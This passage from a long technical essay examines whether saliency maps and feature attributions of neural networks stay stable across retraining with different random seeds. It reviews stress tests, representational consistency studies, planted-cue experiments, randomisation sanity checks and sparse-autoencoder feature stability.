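| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If accuracy on the pixelated photographs follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 copies were about 11 percentage points apart. Accuracy varied far less on photographs with altered brightness and on ObjectNet. The copies' scores on ordinary photographs had little or no correlation with their scores on these tests, so an engineer could not have used them to pick out the copies that cope best with damaged photographs. The BiT copies differed in the type of distribution used for their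 new initial weights as well as in their seeds, so the seed may not account for all of their variation.

Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16 percent of the ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the copies don't differ only in directions in which real images don't vary. But in many of these disagreements, two classes may have had almost the same score, so that a slight difference between the copies changed the label.

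D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more from copy to copy on the new camera's photographs than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the larger variation (p = 0.007). The paper also compares how well two copies' predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two copies did almost equally well for each familiar camera but differed clearly for the new one.

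### Gender and occupation in BERT

The language experiment comes closer to testing which evidence a network uses, because it changes one word at a time. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each encoder 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. They scored "a doctor is walking" against "a woman is walking" and against "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two scores. They repeated this for many occupations and correlated the differences with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

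Across the 100 copies, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the ordinary test score stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, the networks decided whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 96.5 percent, and their correlation with employment ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In both tasks, the ordinary score was a poor guide to how closely a copy followed the employment figures, so a network can do either task well without strong gender associations.

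These correlations don't measure how much a copy depends on gender. The correlation would be 1 even if a copy's similarity scores changed by only a thousandth, as long as they changed in exact proportion to employment. The paper does show two copies whose effects also differed in size.

The experiment also separates pretraining from fine-tuning, which the attribution studies on BERT and CamemBERT did not do. Based on the paper's variance ratios, differences between the five pretraining runs accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in gender correlation on the similarity task and about 26 percent on the pronoun task. Differences between fine-tuning runs that shared an encoder accounted for the rest. Five pretraining runs are too few for a precise estimate, and word attributions may not follow the same pattern.

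### Altered hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues also altered inputs to a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests, and they often order extra tests for patients they are worried about, so the timing and choice of tests can help predict the outcome. The researchers moved each patient's records to a different time of day and, in a second version, also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

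Altering the inputs changed the predicted risks much more in one copy than in another that differed only in the seed, and most of the decisions that flipped in the two copies were for different patients or at different times. This suggests that one copy relied more on hospital routine. The researchers chose what to alter from medical knowledge rather than from a saliency map, and they acknowledge that the removed tests also carry some information about a patient's health.

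### From behaviour to saliency maps

D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks with equal test scores can differ on common inputs, such as blurred photographs and images from new cameras. They computed no attributions, so their results can't show that the saliency maps of any two retrained copies correctly describe a difference between them.

Two networks can score differently on a stress test even if they use the same evidence on ordinary images. For example, both may recognise a golf ball by its dimples, but one may stop detecting the dimples sooner as the picture becomes coarser. Two networks could also be equally accurate on pixelated photographs while relying on different cues. A researcher could compute saliency maps for the 50 copies of ResNet-50 and check whether pairs with less similar maps also disagree more often on damaged photographs.

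### Different internal representations

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) examined the internals of retrained networks. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing the initial weights but keeping the data order the same. Accuracy ranged from 84.4 to 85.9 percent.

Unit 5 in one copy has no particular relation to unit 5 in another, so the researchers compared distances between activations instead of individual units. They ran 1,000 test images through each copy and, at every layer, measured the distance between the activations for each of the 499,500 pairs of images. Two copies' representational consistency is the squared correlation between their lists of distances. It is 1 if the same pairs of images produce similar activations in both copies, and 0 if the lists are unrelated.

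The retrained networks were highly consistent in the first layer. By the last layer, consistency had fallen to 0.44, about as low as between networks trained on entirely separate images of the same ten classes. It fell to 0.71 in a second architecture. In AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, it fell to 0.62 in one of the later layers and was 0.84 in the layer before the output.

The networks differed mostly in how they represented images of the same class. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each class and compared the distances between the ten averages, consistency in the last layer was 0.88. For example, the networks consistently represented cars as more similar to trucks than to frogs, but differed in which cars they represented as most similar to each other. The training labels don't determine how a network arranges the cars, because any arrangement is allowed as long as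 the network labels every car "car".

Consistency was high after the first pass through the training data and then declined, so the differences developed during training and were not simply left over from the initial weights. Training with a dropout rate of 60 percent raised consistency in the last layer from 0.44 to 0.65. These values also depend on the distance measure. Without dropout, last-layer consistency was 0.74 with Euclidean distance, compared with 0.44 with a correlation-based distance.

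*Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) reports more agreement for BERT at a coarser level. It groups layers that work in similar ways, and the groups stayed much the same across three seeds. Two networks with the same layer groups could still represent individual texts differently.

Differences in how two networks arrange images internally make it more plausible that they use different evidence, but don't prove it. For example, one network might place cars of the same colour close together and another might group cars seen from the same angle, while both depend on the wheels to tell cars from other things.

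### Planted cues

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building images with known cues. Teney and colleagues made collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. There were two possible labels, and in the training images all four pictures indicated the correct one, so a network could learn the task from any of them. In each of four test sets, a different picture matched the label and the other three were random. A network that relies only on the digit will be accurate on the digit test set and have chance accuracy on the others.

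With ordinary training, the best of eight networks reached 99.8 percent on the digit test set and about 50 percent on each of the other test sets. Although the networks had different initial weights, none learned to use anything but the digit. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, by contrast, the initial weights determine which of two cues a network learns. The likely reason for the difference is that their two cues are equally easy to learn, while a digit is much easier to learn than a photograph of a coat or a truck. The initial weights may determine which cue a network learns only when the cues are about equally easy, as a car's wheels and headlights might be.

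The collage test doesn't show whether two copies use the same part of the digit. Teney and colleagues report that networks trained in the ordinary way used only a few of the digit's pixels, so the copies' saliency maps could still differ within the digit's quarter of the image.

Networks could also learn the other cues. Among eight networks trained with the two penalties that push networks towards different but natural features, and then fine-tuned, one reached 90.9 percent on house numbers, one 81.4 percent on clothing and one 67.4 percent on vehicles. A network trained directly on any one of these cues does about as well. So even when several good solutions exist, ordinary retraining may not find them.

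Teney and colleagues found something similar with microscope images of tissue, where the task is to detect tumours in images from new hospitals. The benchmark's creators reported that ten networks trained from scratch with different seeds varied widely in accuracy on such images. Teney and colleagues kept all but the last layer of one of these networks fixed and retrained a simple classifier on top. Its accuracy at the test hospital was 68.4 percent, with almost no variation between seeds, so the wide variation must have come from the earlier layers. With their penalties, the best classifier on the same fixed layers reached about 82 percent, so those layers already held useful evidence that ordinary training of the final classifier did not use.

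In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues trained classifiers for hair colour, fluid around the lungs and Alzheimer's disease on data in which the label was associated with the person's sex to varying degrees. They ranked image regions by their typical attribution across the test set and compared the ranking with that of a network trained to recognise sex. The rankings were more similar when the association was stronger, and this similarity was stable across seeds. Weakening the regions the method identified improved accuracy for the group with the worst results, which is evidence that the classifiers had used them. But the rankings summarise many images, so they could be stable even if the maps for individual images were not.

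### Testing one network with another's map

A more direct test is to remove the features that one network's map ranks highest and measure how much a second network's output changes. The brain-scan experiment by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues was similar. The alterations that reversed one network's diagnoses mostly failed to reverse another's, which suggests that the networks had learned to use different evidence.

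A larger experiment on photographs suggests the opposite. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) gradually sharpened a blurred photograph, starting with the areas that one network's map ranked highest. They recorded a second network's confidence in the label at each step and averaged it over the steps. On their scale, 0 is the second network's average confidence for fully blurred photographs and 1 is its confidence for the originals. They made the maps with iGOS++, a method that searches for small areas that raise or lower the network's confidence the most.

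Most networks scored between 0.9 and 0.97 with their own maps, and about 0.8 with the map of a different architecture. Copies of the same architecture trained with different seeds scored about 0.87 to 0.96. This range may include copies tested with their own maps, in which case scores between different copies would be nearer the lower end. Even so, an area that was enough for one copy was usually almost enough for another.

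Retrained copies can pass this test and still rely on different evidence. If one copy's map reveals the headlights first, a second copy may recognise the car from them even though it would normally rely on the wheels. Jiang and colleagues found that networks can often recognise an object from different parts of a photograph. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that preserved at least 90 percent of the network's confidence. A standard ResNet50 had about seven such sets per photograph. Three copies of ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe averaged about nine, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 between copies. Two copies could share all nine sets and still have maps that highlight different ones. However, the similar counts don't show that the copies share any sets, because each copy's sets could be made of different patches.

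The score also depends on which network's maps supply the areas. ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, scored 0.82 with areas from VGG19's maps, but VGG19 scored only 0.65 with areas from ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues infer that older networks use fewer features, most of which the newer ones also use. Two retrained copies could differ in the same way, and testing in only one direction would miss it.

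### What a decisive test would need

None of these experiments removes the top features of one copy's ordinary saliency map, such as an input gradient, and compares the effect on that copy with the effect on many retrained ones. Such a test would have to account for the drop in accuracy that removal causes by itself. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), blanking out a random 90 percent of each ImageNet photograph reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but a classifier trained on photographs blanked out in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

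Retraining after the removal avoids this problem, but *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that it measures which features matter for accuracy overall, not for one prediction. Retraining also replaces the network whose map is in question. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes networks that reached 92 to 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained and tested on only 5 percent of each image's pixels, selected with the help of a different architecture. The selected pixels clearly contain enough information to learn from. But the second architecture might use other pixels if it had the whole image, and the positions of the selected pixels may reveal the first network's label.

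A better solution is to include images with missing parts in the training data from the start. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) divided images into 16 patches, trained networks on a mixture of intact images and images with one patch missing, and then tested attribution methods by deleting one patch at a time. The methods' scores hardly changed with the training seed, but this shows only that the maps fit their own networks about equally well each time. With several copies trained this way, a researcher could delete the patch ranked highest in copy A's map and measure how much copy B's score drops.

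The drop needs a comparison with other ways of choosing what to remove. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies deletion tests to models of the Earth system, removes inputs in random order and in order of their size as controls. For retrained networks, a useful measure would be

transfer = (drop with A's map − drop with random removal) / (drop with B's map − drop with random removal)

where all the drops are in B's score. Suppose B's score falls by 0.6 if the researcher follows B's own map, by 0.1 with random removal and by 0.5 with A's map. The transfer is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so B depends heavily on the features that A's map ranks highest. If the drop with A's map were only 0.15, the transfer would be 0.1. The result means little if B's own map does no better than random removal, because then the map has failed to find what B uses, or B has enough other evidence to do without it. To detect such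 alternatives, the researcher would also have to remove several patches together.

The researcher could check the whole procedure by removing entire pictures from the collages. The transfer should be close to 0 between a network that uses only the digit and one that uses only the clothing, and close to 1 between two ordinary copies that both use the digit.

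## What one network's saliency map can show

Most people who use a saliency map have one network and no retrained copies to test it against. Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict from images of tumour tissue which patients will respond to a drug. For one patient, the network predicts a response, and the map highlights immune cells at the tumour's edge. A pathologist might conclude any of the following:

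- This network relied on the immune cells for this patient.
- Networks trained this way rely on the immune cells.
- The immune cells help to predict who will respond to the drug.

The hospital then retrains the network with a new seed. The second copy makes the same prediction for the patient, but its map highlights the nuclei of the tumour cells. This map has no bearing on what the original network relied on. The conclusion about the original network may still be wrong, but the pathologist can test it without a second copy, for example by blurring the immune cells and checking whether the prediction changes. If the original map is an input gradient, it may largely reflect directions in which tissue images never vary. It would then describe the network's slope correctly but not what the network uses to tell patients apart.

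One network's saliency map is a sample of one, so a retrained copy with a different map weakens conclusions drawn from the first about networks trained this way. The ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured for ResNet18 on Imagenette imply that about three quarters of a typical gradient map's squared length is specific to the copy, compared with about 15 percent for Grad-CAM at the last layer.

The conclusion about the drug depends on the network's accuracy as well as on its map. If the network predicts well for new patients because of the immune cells, then these cells help to predict the response, at least for similar patients. The second copy suggests that the nuclei help too, which mainly undermines the assumption that the parts a map leaves dark don't matter. Woerl and colleagues likewise write that varying attributions needn't be wrong but must be "at least incomplete at times".

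Agreement between copies wouldn't settle the question about the drug either. If most of the patients who responded came from one laboratory that stains its slides a darker purple, every copy might rely on the colour, and the maps would then agree without helping the pathologist learn anything about tumours.

### What researchers have concluded from the divergence

Woerl and colleagues distinguish between explaining a classifier and explaining the phenomenon it models. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier's decisions are fair needs an explanation of the classifier. A scientist who wants to know which tissue features are associated with an outcome needs an explanation of the phenomenon, and uses the classifier only as a tool. For the scientist, the initial weights are an "extrinsic" factor, because they affect the map but have nothing to do with tumours. Woerl and colleagues conclude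 that saliency methods tend to capture information about "the model, and not the phenomenon modelled". This interpretation fits the evidence well, because retrained copies of a network that compute different functions should have different maps, even if no copy is faulty.

Watson and colleagues suspect a fault in the networks. They thought accidental correlations might explain differences in the background of X-rays, and they took differences over the lungs and heart as a sign that the copies had learned different sets of causal features. They consider both undesirable because, ideally, a network would learn all the causal links in the data. That standard is demanding, because a network trained to produce correct labels gains little from learning a second sign of a disease it can already recognise from one. Even a network that had learned every sign could weight redundant signs differently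 after each training run, as in the two-column table.

Watson and colleagues argue by elimination that if the explanations are accurate, the inconsistency must come from the networks. As one check on the explanations, they trained a classifier to recognise the digit from the map alone. But a classifier could also recognise a digit from its outline, which a program can draw without any network, so this check doesn't show that a map describes the network. Their results with integrated gradients are stronger, but they show only that the copies compute different functions, not that the differences matter for real images.

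According to Black and colleagues, inconsistent attributions suggest that networks reach the same prediction by different processes. Their own theorem limits this interpretation, because it describes two classifiers that give every possible input the same label but have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. If an experimenter covers or blurs part of a photograph, the result is also a possible input, so either both labels change or neither does. No test based on labels could therefore show that the two classifiers rely on different evidence. They differ only in how their scores rise and fall between changes of label. Different gradients imply that the classifiers compute different functions, but not that they base their labels on different evidence.

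Apicella and colleagues are more cautious. They use "decision-basis multiplicity" to describe networks that give an input the same label based on different features. They treat low overlap between maps as evidence of this, but not as conclusive evidence that the networks "implement different causal mechanisms". In their conclusion, however, they write that some networks with nearly identical performance relied on different confidence distributions or "different subsets of input features". Low overlap alone can't establish that networks relied on different features. Evidence that retrained networks behave differently has to come from other experiments, such as stress tests.

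Whatever the answer to this question, the researchers recommend treating an input as an uncertain case when several good networks disagree strongly about it, instead of presenting one explanation without qualification.

### A map that ignored the weights

A saliency map that changes with the random seed is better than one that never changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation has to change when the weights do. The two runs in the two-column table ended with different weights, so a method that gave both models the same gradient map would be wrong about at least one of them.

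To find out which methods depend on the weights, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, from the output layer down until all the weights were random. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. The networks included Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. The maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a network or training data.

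After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, and the ranking of the pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. The shape probably survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which brings the picture into the map.

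In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after a network was trained on random diagnoses, it couldn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Input gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero.

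These results cast doubt on some of the more repeatable maps in the X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, where Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation each passed at least one comparison between retrained copies. The maps may have agreed because they traced the same outlines in the X-ray rather than because the copies had learned the same thing. An engineer who chooses an attribution method for its stability could choose one whose maps don't depend on the network.

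But passing the randomisation test doesn't make a method accurate. A program that turned a network's weights into a pattern of static would pass, because the static would change whenever the weights did. A useful map should change when the network relies on different evidence and stay the same otherwise. The input gradient passes the test, but it also changes when the slope of the network's output changes in directions in which real images never vary. So the sceptic is wrong to demand a map that never changes, but may still be right that a particular difference between two maps doesn't matter.

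### Coarser statements

A statement about a saliency map can remain true after retraining if it leaves out details that depend on the seed. In the two-column table, the two runs divided the credit differently, but the attributions for the input (1, 1) add up to 2 in both. Someone who reports only this total will report the same number for every seed.

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, compared fine and coarse attributions for networks that plan delivery routes by repeatedly choosing the next stop from 50 customers and a depot. Afifi computed input gradients for these choices, then summed the attributions for each location and, separately, for each of four families of information: capacity and demand, geometry, time windows, and a remainder that includes the current state of the route.

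The study covers three network architectures, each in two versions. In the strict version, the program blocks any choice that would break a rule, such as exceeding the vehicle's capacity. In the penalty version, the network may break rules during training but incurs a penalty when it does. Afifi compared four copies of each design, trained with different seeds, which gives six pairs per design.

| Architecture | Version | Same top location | Same top family |
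|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Strict | 50.4% | 98.5% |
| Attention | Penalty | 51.2% | 94.8% |
| Graph | Strict | 51.7% | 80.8% |
| Graph | Penalty | 52.0% | 62.7% |
| Graph with experts | Strict | 50.9% | 89.4% |
| Graph with experts | Penalty | 50.4% | 63.1% |

For every design, retrained copies agreed more often on the top family than on the top location, but they would also do so by chance. Random picks would agree 25 percent of the time among four families and about 2 percent of the time among 51 locations. Two copies that agree on the top location half the time therefore agree far more often than they would by chance. Afifi attributes the remaining disagreement to many locations having similar scores.

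The high agreement for the attention networks may be less informative than it seems. Capacity and demand received about 60 percent of these networks' gradient attributions on average. If this family came first in a random 97 percent of each copy's choices, two copies would agree at least 94 percent of the time. The explanation "capacity and demand mattered most" would then be stable, but a dispatcher would get it for almost every stop. The top family also depends on the method, since time windows received the largest share in the attention networks with integrated gradients. Across the designs, agreement on the top family under the two alternative methods was between 63 and 85 percent.

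The attention networks also did worst in a version of the randomisation test. Altering the data at the top location changed the network's choice 47 percent of the time in trained attention networks and 27 percent of the time in those with random weights. For the plain graph networks, the figures were 49 and 12 percent. The most repeatable maps again depended least on training, and Afifi concludes that part of the attention networks' saliency comes from their architecture rather than from what they learned.

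Coarsening worked as intended in the artificial example by Laberge and colleagues. The five networks disagreed about the order of the interchangeable features x₁ and x₂, but all five correctly ranked both above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, which has no influence on the true output.

Coarser statements also contain less information. If one copy relies on a car's wheels and another on its headlights, "the network looked at the car" is true of both, but it doesn't show which copy will fail when the wheels are out of view.

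### Unstable features in sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders has produced a similar contrast between unstable details and a stable whole, but the random seed plays a different role there. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the internal activations of a finished model. It approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one stands for something a person can name, such as a grammatical role. (These features are not parts of the input.)

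In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They changed only the autoencoders' initial weights and kept GPT-2 the same. The differences between the autoencoders therefore come from the explanation tool, like the differences between two LIME explanations of one network, and are not evidence that retrained language models work differently.

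Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. Gerasimov and colleagues counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.7. About 52 percent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Switching off unstable features harmed GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often.

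As a group, the unstable features covered largely the same subspace in every autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders find the same subspace but represent it with different sets of directions. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, of which 80 could point anywhere in 32 dimensions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the two-column table, where the data determine only the sum of the weights.

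For GPT-2, "the same subspace" is a fairly weak claim, because the subspace had an effective size of about 60 percent of all dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of a typical direction's squared length. A more convincing result is that a classifier trained to pick out one autoencoder's unstable features by their directions alone worked almost as well on other autoencoders. The researchers acknowledge that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

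They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable across seeds, although their automatically generated descriptions could still score well. Stability across seeds therefore helps to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one here, but not with guided backpropagation, because its maps look the same for both.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about these tools in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that larger autoencoders recover more of a fixed set of basic features, starting with the most common. On two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70 percent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to about 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. But Peng and colleagues varied only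 the autoencoders' size and training data, and didn't retrain the models they were explaining. To study retraining, a researcher would have to train autoencoders on several separately trained copies of the language model, such as the nine small Pythia runs, and check whether features in different copies respond to the same texts.

### What an average map explains

Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many retrained networks to reduce the noise from training. Averaging n maps raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. The average of several networks' gradients is the gradient of their average score, and Laberge and colleagues note that the same holds for any attribution method that is linear in the model, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For these methods, the average map is therefore a correct map for an ensemble that averages the networks' scores, but only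 approximately correct for one that votes on labels.

The equality fails for methods that discard signs. If a pixel has a gradient of 3 in one network and −3 in another, the average score has a gradient of 0 there, but the average of the two absolute values is 3. Grad-CAM has a similar problem because it sets negative values to zero.

An average map can be wrong about the network in use. If 70 of 100 copies rely on the immune cells and 30 on the nuclei, the average map mostly highlights the immune cells. A pathologist whose hospital uses one of the 30 would see the immune cells highlighted, even though that network relies on the nuclei. The network's own map is more relevant to its prediction for a given patient, however noisy the map may be.

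The average map describes the training procedure, including the choices an engineer makes before seeing any data. In the two-column table, training keeps the difference between the two weights constant. If the engineer draws both starting weights from the same distribution, the difference is zero on average, and the average map gives each column a score of 1. If the engineer instead draws w₁ with an average of 0.5 and w₂ with an average of 0.1, the average map gives the columns 1.2 and 0.8, even though the data are the same. More training runs make these scores more precise but don't bring them closer to an even split.

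To illustrate what a single network leaves out, Woerl and colleagues also adjusted the pixels of an image to raise the score for a class such as "church" or "golf ball", once using a single ResNet18 and once using 20 copies together. The images made with 20 copies were often cleaner and appeared to show more complete features of the class, which suggests that each copy learns only part of what the 20 learn together. They call the analogy non-rigorous and add that even the images made with 20 copies show a limited understanding of the objects.

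For a scientist who wants to learn about tumours, a further problem is that averaging over seeds removes only one extrinsic factor. The architecture and training settings still affect the average map. Woerl and colleagues point out that averaging over architectures as well would be difficult, partly because it isn't clear which ones to include. Averaging also doesn't remove a misleading cue that all the copies share. If every copy relies on the darker purple stain, an average of 100 maps will show the stain more clearly than any single map does.
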